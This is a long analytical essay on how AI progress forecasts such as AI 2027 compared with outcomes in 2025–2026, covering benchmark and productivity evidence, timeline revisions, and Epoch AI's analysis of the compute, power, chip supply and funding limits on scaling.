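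The authors graded their own work, which is a weakness, especially where a grade rests on their own estimate. They don't appear to have been lenient in February, but the improvement since then is harder to interpret. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but it had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation. The dropped predictions included the SWE-bench miss, so part of the higher grade may come from a change in what the authors counted.

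The August review also found wrong predictions that had little to do with AI's abilities. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had. The largest error was about public opinion, since the survey the authors had chosen showed no rise in how many people considered AI an important problem.

### Forecasters who expected too little

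A forecast that predicts progress too early can still be more accurate than the alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

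Todd included himself. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August he joined LEAP, a panel on which experts and superforecasters answer the same questions about AI. Some of the results were:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
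| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

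Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath and expected AI to score 97% in 2030. AI came within three points of that score more than three years early. *AI 2027* itself also underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The gap was widest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and that it had since solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress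 in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Some forecasts were too high. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and suggested reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. In a separate survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

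Todd gave two reasons for his mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he often predicted a number halfway between the two trends. He had also misread how test scores rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another 2 points every six months will predict 10% after a further 18 months. If the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, but a forecaster who expects a fixed gain in points will predict scores that are far too low in the early years.

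This is strong evidence that forecasters as a whole weren't exaggerating. However, most of Todd's questions concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Marcus and Davis had expected the fastest progress in those subjects. Accurate predictions of test scores also don't settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. It adds that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still have long timelines. That person thinks the tests are a poor guide to everything else. Whether the tests are a poor guide depends on how AI performs in actual work.

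### Developers with and without AI

Critics of AI have often cited a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. The randomisation matters because developers might otherwise use AI only where it helps.

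The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. AI probably slowed these developers down, but the trial left a lot of doubt about how much. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an independent blogger's commentary, the developers thought AI was speeding them up. Their mistake still matters because many later estimates of uplift, including those from Anthropic's staff, come from asking people how much AI helps them.

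METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

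METR doesn't trust these numbers as a measure of AI's effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR offered them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. The lower pay probably contributed, since the first trial had paid $150. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20.

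Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 4% less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving will be 4%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19.

The trial had other problems too. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR considered its estimates a likely lower bound and thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase.

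METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went further, saying the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". The blogger objected to people citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, and is right about the number, since it describes ten people and a biased selection of their tasks. But treating the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current AI would be an even bigger mistake, because the slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. Developers have since become so attached to newer tools that METR can't easily repeat the experiment, though the first trial showed that such attachment doesn't prove AI makes them faster.

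### Paid projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

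The 2025 score strongly supported the complaint that forecasts overstate current capabilities, since AI was then scoring very well on many tests but failing almost every paid project. Thirteen months later, the best score was more than 16 times as high. That rise is hard to explain as improvement on tidy, artificial tasks alone. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects out of five, so a client who needs dependable work would have to check everything it delivered. Freelance projects also have a brief and a clear end, unlike much of an employee's work, and Fable 5.2 fell short on employee work in Epoch AI's trial.

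AI models look less capable in AI companies' internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models could complete with 80% success inside the companies. He found that METR's trend would imply time horizons for equally capable models that were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the path in *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

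A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At four months each, they would delay a forecast by 20 months if the ratio stayed the same. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either projection. If so, the trend's slope is wrong as well as its starting point, and the delay could be much longer. But four months is a short period for judging a slope, and Naam had to reconstruct METR's side of the comparison from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

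Redwood Research had earlier estimated a much smaller gap, with AI's horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. It also thought the gap wasn't growing quickly. Redwood was discussing 50% success rather than 80%, which may account for some of the disagreement with Naam. Redwood also found that it had underestimated AI on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. It had expected AI's horizon on them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long.

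Together, Redwood's estimates imply that the same AI can have time horizons 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of software work than on another. A forecaster who uses a single number can therefore overstate AI's ability at ordinary company tasks and understate it at checkable ones. It is hard to say whether METR's figure is "too high" without specifying the kind of work.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

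Marcus's objection about reliability applies even to simple tasks, since an AI might occasionally fail at them. In November 2026, Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) with 544 questions that people find easy. They built the collection starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% correctly on one try.

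The researchers then required a model to be right consistently, both when they repeated a question and when they asked close variants of it. By that standard, the five best models averaged 86%. Simple arithmetic predicts a drop of about this size. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time, so testing it only once misses most of that unreliability.

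The researchers deliberately looked for questions that trip models up, so the result doesn't mean that AI gets 14% of easy questions wrong in everyday use. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual problems than with text. These failures may have little effect on a programming agent that works entirely in text. They matter more for a forecast that AI will soon do virtually all cognitive work, because much of that work involves looking at things.

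### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The forecasters responded to much of this evidence by moving their dates later and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, then reported in April 2026 that both had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
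|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both once expected AGI much later. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2030 by the end of 2020, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Their shift to later dates in 2025 therefore interrupted a long trend towards earlier ones.

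Kokotajlo first delayed his forecast in February 2025, before publication, when Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded him of one of the critics' main arguments, that AI would take longer to get from high benchmark scores to real work. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because outsiders had found mistakes in the timelines model and partly because of METR's developer trial. He moved it again in November because of the new AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had.

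Then progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Some commenters replied that the 80% horizon was already growing more slowly than the 50% one, but the 80% horizon kept rising quickly. The best public model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and Todd dates the first 3-hour horizon at that level to April 2026. That is about 3.6 doublings in 13 months, or again about one every three and a half months, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

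In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. His impression of one model is weak grounds for lowering the requirement, but the original figure of three years was also a guess.

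By August, Lifland and colleagues had moved their dates slightly earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. He checked his estimate partly against the grading of *AI 2027*. If events continued at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The forecast returned to 2027 on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR assessed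 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially. Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

The milestone differs from AGI and from the Automated Coder, which the spring and summer updates had focused on. The authors put the chances of AGI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, so even under their own assumptions its arrival in 2027 wasn't certain.

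Some people who take short timelines seriously thought the revision went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with its direction in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that people should have made much of this update months earlier, from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made the more basic objection that evidence of AI automating AI research doesn't show that the resulting AI will be superhuman at everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody has yet collected.

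Newspapers treated the later dates forecast in 2025 as an admission that *AI 2027* was wrong. Ten months later, that looks premature. The return to 2027 doesn't prove the scenario right either, because it is another forecast. Within two years, Kokotajlo's dates moved about three years later and then much of the way back, which is a good reason to give any one of them a wide margin of error.

### Which versions of the complaint hold up

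Most forecasters underestimated AI from 2025 to 2026, which contradicts the general claim that they have been inflating its abilities. The experts who thought AI would not solve a great mathematical problem until the 2050s appear to have been much further off than *AI 2027*. The claim that AI has progressed only on tests has also become hard to defend, given how much scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen and how much customers now pay for AI.

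Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. It doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, which also called the agents of 2025 unreliable, but it is a good objection to treating a 50% time horizon, or one correct answer, as proof that an AI can do a job unsupervised. Naam's figures suggest that the difference between such results and unsupervised work is large even inside the companies that build the models, although its exact size depends on a reconstruction.

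AI companies' revenue has beaten nearly every forecast, but Todd found no large effect yet on GDP or employment. That is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take time to change how they work. Todd and most other forecasters had also predicted that the wider economy would have changed little by this stage. The lack of economic transformation therefore counts against the more excited descriptions of current AI, but much less against the timelines.

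*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In their latest grading, the authors estimate that real progress has been roughly 70–90% as fast as in the story. Its most serious overstatement was how much AI was already helping researchers in April 2025, and a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development is especially sensitive to that number. But by November 2026, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is correct, the speed-up from AI had gone from well behind the story to about five months ahead of it.

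## How fast can computing power grow?

In 2025, the hardware predictions in *AI 2027* stayed closer to schedule than its other predictions. But one year is weak evidence about the next five, and a forecast for the 2030s usually depends on compute growing for most of that time. In 2024, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, while mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s. Epoch AI published a detailed study that year, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether anything would make fourfold growth technically impossible before 2030.

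### Four limits on training in 2030

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that a company could carry out by the end of the decade under each of four limits. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest possible training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
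| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays similar to those of current chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest limit. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 MW. If growth continued at fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would be 5,000 times bigger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the work done per watt, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. That is slightly more than Epoch AI expected at the largest single site, but a company can train one model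 across several data centres, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra.

A run of that size would also need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate was that one company could devote 100 million to training by 2030, so chip supply was less of a constraint than power.

Data was the most uncertain of the four. AI developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the public web had about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its training data, and the compute needed is proportional to the product of the two. Using the whole web would therefore take about 30 × 30 = 900 times as much compute, or up to about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. Going further would require images, video or AI-written text. Epoch AI guessed that generating good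 enough text might double the cost of training.

Latency is the delay before a calculation finishes, however many chips share the work. A model learns from one batch of data at a time and has to update before starting the next. Suppose a company links data centres across the United States, and each update takes 110 milliseconds because signals travel through thousands of kilometres of fibre. The company can make about 240 million updates in 300 days. Larger batches get more out of each update, but only up to a point, so latency eventually limits training. Epoch AI found that this limit was still far off.

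Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be technically feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for the chips and data centres, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

So far the forecast is on schedule. The largest training runs in 2024 used around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest that Epoch AI has identified since, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about ten times as many. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would require another 400-fold increase, which at fourfold growth a year would take 4.3 years, until late 2029. But companies publish little about how they train their best models, so nobody outside them knows whether the trend has held since Grok 4.

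Epoch AI appears to have been too cautious about power. Its central estimate was that all American AI data centres together would have about 30 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the world's AI data centres already had tens of gigawatts by late 2025, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that growth could continue until 2030. It listed nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the credible reasons for a slowdown.

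### How many chips exist

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 16 million were running, because data centres need time to install new chips. We can check Dean's forecasts for *AI 2027* against these figures.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
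|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100-equivalents | About 7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

Dean's starting figure was a little high and his growth rate too low, so the errors nearly cancelled out by the end of 2025. The estimates aren't precise enough to show which total was closer. Epoch AI infers sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most figures in its *AI Chip Sales* could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. Epoch AI also defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, whereas Dean's measure also accounts for the length of the numbers, though the two usually give similar results.

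The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing more slowly. It has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it rose about sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between generations of chips, because Nvidia's latest accounts did not yet include any sales of its new Rubin chips.

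If the flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate. The following table starts from a stock of 20 million, about 13 million of which arrived in 2025, and does not subtract chips that wear out.

| Yearly growth in new chips | Stock at the end of 2026 | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 million | 47 million |
| 2-fold | 47 million | 100 million |
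| 2.5-fold | 53 million | 137 million |
| *AI 2027*'s forecast | 40 million | 100 million |

*AI 2027*'s figure for the end of 2027 requires the flow of new chips to double each year, which is slower than recent growth. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock of computing power would more than double in two years, as the first row shows.

Broadcom, a large chip supplier, was still growing quickly in late 2026. In the third quarter, it shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of that increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, so Broadcom is unlikely to repeat it every quarter.

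### The leading companies' share

The leading companies' compute matters more for AI progress than the world's total, and it has been growing faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 390,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, slightly faster than the 3.4-fold annual growth in *AI 2027*. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's compute cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that cost has been growing about fourfold a year.

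A company can grow faster than its suppliers only by taking a larger share of what they make. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in about five. Their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate long before their share reached 100%, unless the world's rate rose. The slowdown would come sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX also kept expanding.

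Growth could slow from fourfold to 2.5-fold around the end of the decade, even if every factory meets its targets. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then. Companies could still train new models with the chips they had, and chips would keep getting better.

Raw operations also understate how much more work new chips can do when they run finished models. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the index behind the first figure includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Dettmers was right that slow memory leaves arithmetic circuits idle, but manufacturers have recently improved memory faster than arithmetic. Performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years since the early 2010s,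 and Nvidia's latest chips continue that trend, contrary to his claim that it had stopped rising. However, Epoch AI agrees with him that number formats have little or no room left to shrink.

### Packaging, memory and silicon

To make more chips, chip designers need more packaging, more memory and more of the silicon wafers that hold the processors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, all three have been in tight supply since 2023, but for different reasons.

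Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's capacity for the main method of advanced packaging. They also bought more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory, measured by value. Outbidding every other buyer would therefore increase their supply of either by at most a ninth. Any further growth has to come from new production lines.

TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a planned 34,000 a month at the end of 2024. Even so, Epoch AI considered packaging hard to scale up quickly in 2024, because each new facility needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

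Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Memory makers had met much of the earlier demand by converting lines that made ordinary memory. Converting lines is faster than building a factory, but it pushed up the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and the makers have a limited number of lines to convert. American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, not counting permits, so a decision to expand in late 2025 would probably add little before 2028.

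The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so they could still outbid the makers of phones and laptops. If their use doubles every year and total supply stays fixed, they will need 24% in 2026, 48% in 2027 and 96% in 2028. Supply will grow, but in 2024 Epoch AI expected growth of only 5–20% a year. These figures support Dean's guess that wafers would start to hold back chip production after 2027. Rubin and similar chips also need TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI anticipates a more serious bottleneck there over the next few years.

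TSMC needs two years to upgrade an existing factory, including a wait of 12–18 months for equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML. A new factory takes even longer, so one started in 2027 can't relieve a wafer shortage in 2028. TSMC also makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and every growth rate given here assumes that no war or disaster interrupts its work.

Buyers have so far responded to shortages by paying and ordering more. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Those orders encourage suppliers to expand, though memory makers may hesitate if they suspect demand will collapse before a new factory opens.

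### Electricity, construction and money

Electricity is mainly a problem of time rather than cost, because a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that if AI companies paid to build and run gas power stations for all their new chips, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%. Because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient, the increase would be about 40% in 2030.

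Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new American plants were waiting about five years on average to connect to the grid. New transmission lines took about ten years, and electrical transformers up to two. These delays are why AI companies want power stations next to their data centres, though such arrangements can cause disputes. When Amazon arranged to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid its share of the grid's costs.

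These delays have not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power and cost about $35 billion. At ten months per doubling, a 5 GW site would follow about 22 months later. The record for computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 according to Epoch AI, because each new site also has more efficient chips.

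That record is good evidence that builders can work quickly, but weaker evidence about the years after 2028. A very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so companies planned most of the record-holders of 2025 and 2026 when projects were smaller and power was easier to find. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would slow the growth in OpenAI's spending, which was then rising about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's 2026 budget instead implied threefold growth. The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet, but Epoch AI expected the largest delays later, when projects would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

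Longer training runs are another source of growth that will run out. Since 2020, companies have made their longest runs about 1.4 times as long each year, which lets them do more computation on the same chips. Epoch AI expects run lengths to stop growing at about nine months, probably around 2027, because by the end of a longer run the methods and chips would be out of date. Without that factor of 1.4, fourfold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 2.9-fold unless companies used more chips instead.

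Money may be the hardest limit to overcome. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending 70% more buys about 2.2 times as much new compute as the year before. World spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of the world economy.

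Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, compared with about $60 trillion that the world's employers pay all their workers. Investors would spend $8 trillion only if AI were already doing a large part of the world's work. Epoch AI therefore called the current growth of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Nesov argues for a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028*.

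This is the best version of the hardware objection, because it doesn't depend on any one shortage or on chips reaching a physical limit. But it applies only if AI fails to produce enormous revenue by the end of the decade, and a forecaster who expects AGI by then expects that revenue too. To refute such a forecast with this argument, a critic needs a separate reason to doubt that AI will become so useful.

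### The shortage of 2026

Customers were already short of compute in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic cut customers' usage limits at peak hours. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal, which included part of another site, could cost up to $15 billion a year. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported that shortages were changing how businesses bought cloud capacity and priced AI projects.

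Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how far demand might outgrow supply. Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimated how many tokens they could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model. For each step, it calculated how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, then used the longer time. These theoretical speeds were about five times too high on average, so Epoch AI adjusted the results to fit 111 real tests.

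The chips' output depends heavily on the length of each request. They could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works on a large programming project. Long requests need far more memory and arithmetic because the model reads stored data about all the earlier text each time it generates a token.

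Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, based partly on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used that many, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, which the chips could supply even for long requests. But some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, demand would reach about 4 billion a second, far more than the chips could supply for long requests.

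The growth rates of supply and demand are more worrying than their levels. Token use at Google and across the industry has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. Even if supply started at ten times demand, demand would catch up in a little over two years. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later measured for agents, demand would catch up in about three years.

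These numbers are rough, and total token counts mix large models with small ones. If a small model can do a job that used to need a large one, customers can use more tokens without needing more chips. Demand for compute may therefore grow much more slowly than token use, even if token use grows tenfold. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive and ordinary users to shift to smaller ones, rather than a general loss of access.

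A shortage of compute for customers doesn't have to stop training, because a company can use many of the same chips for either. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. If it moved half of the chips serving customers to research, its research compute would rise by 50%, the same increase as about three and a half months of growth at fourfold a year. It could also cut back on experiments to make its largest training run bigger without taking chips from customers. For example, a company that raised a run's share of its compute from 10% to 40% could make the run four times as large with no new chips.

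Each of these moves works only once, and each has a drawback. Fewer experiments mean slower progress in algorithms, and fewer chips for customers mean less revenue to buy the next chips. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI shifted its allocation of compute the other way, towards customers, so Anton Leicht's worry that serving customers would use up the compute that progress needs is reasonable. But the shortage also lets companies charge more, and a company that expects to build an Automated Coder within a year has a strong reason to put research first. In that case, customers would notice the shortage well before it slowed training.

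### What slower growth does to a date

Suppose that an AI milestone needs a million times as much effective compute as today's best model. If compute grows c-fold and algorithmic efficiency a-fold each year, the wait in years is

T = 6 / log₁₀(c × a),

because a million is six factors of ten.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait |
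|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 5.6 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 7.7 years |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10 years |

Halving the factor by which compute grows each year adds about two years to the forecast timeline. If algorithmic progress also slows because researchers have less compute for experiments, that adds a little over two more years.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. If growth stays at 12-fold a year for two years and then drops to 4-fold, the wait is 8.4 years instead of 10. A milestone that needs only 100 times today's effective compute would arrive after 1.9 years, before the slowdown began. So a shortage in 2028 could delay a milestone forecast for the mid-2030s by years without affecting one forecast for 2027.

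Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made a similar calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using OpenAI's spending plans reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the past rate. They found a delay of about two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability, four years for one-month tasks at 50%, and seven years for one-month tasks at 80%.

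In their comparison of Llama and Qwen models, ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8 when algorithms stayed the same. Combining this with the past trend in time horizons, they estimated that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the time horizon doubles about every seven months. If compute growth falls to twofold and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time rises to a little over nine months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, it rises to fourteen months.

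The authors also checked two of their assumptions. Their main model leaves out human researchers. When they included them, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The other check had a much larger effect. The biggest models in their comparison had gained slightly less from extra compute than the smaller ones, and building that pattern into the forecast raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

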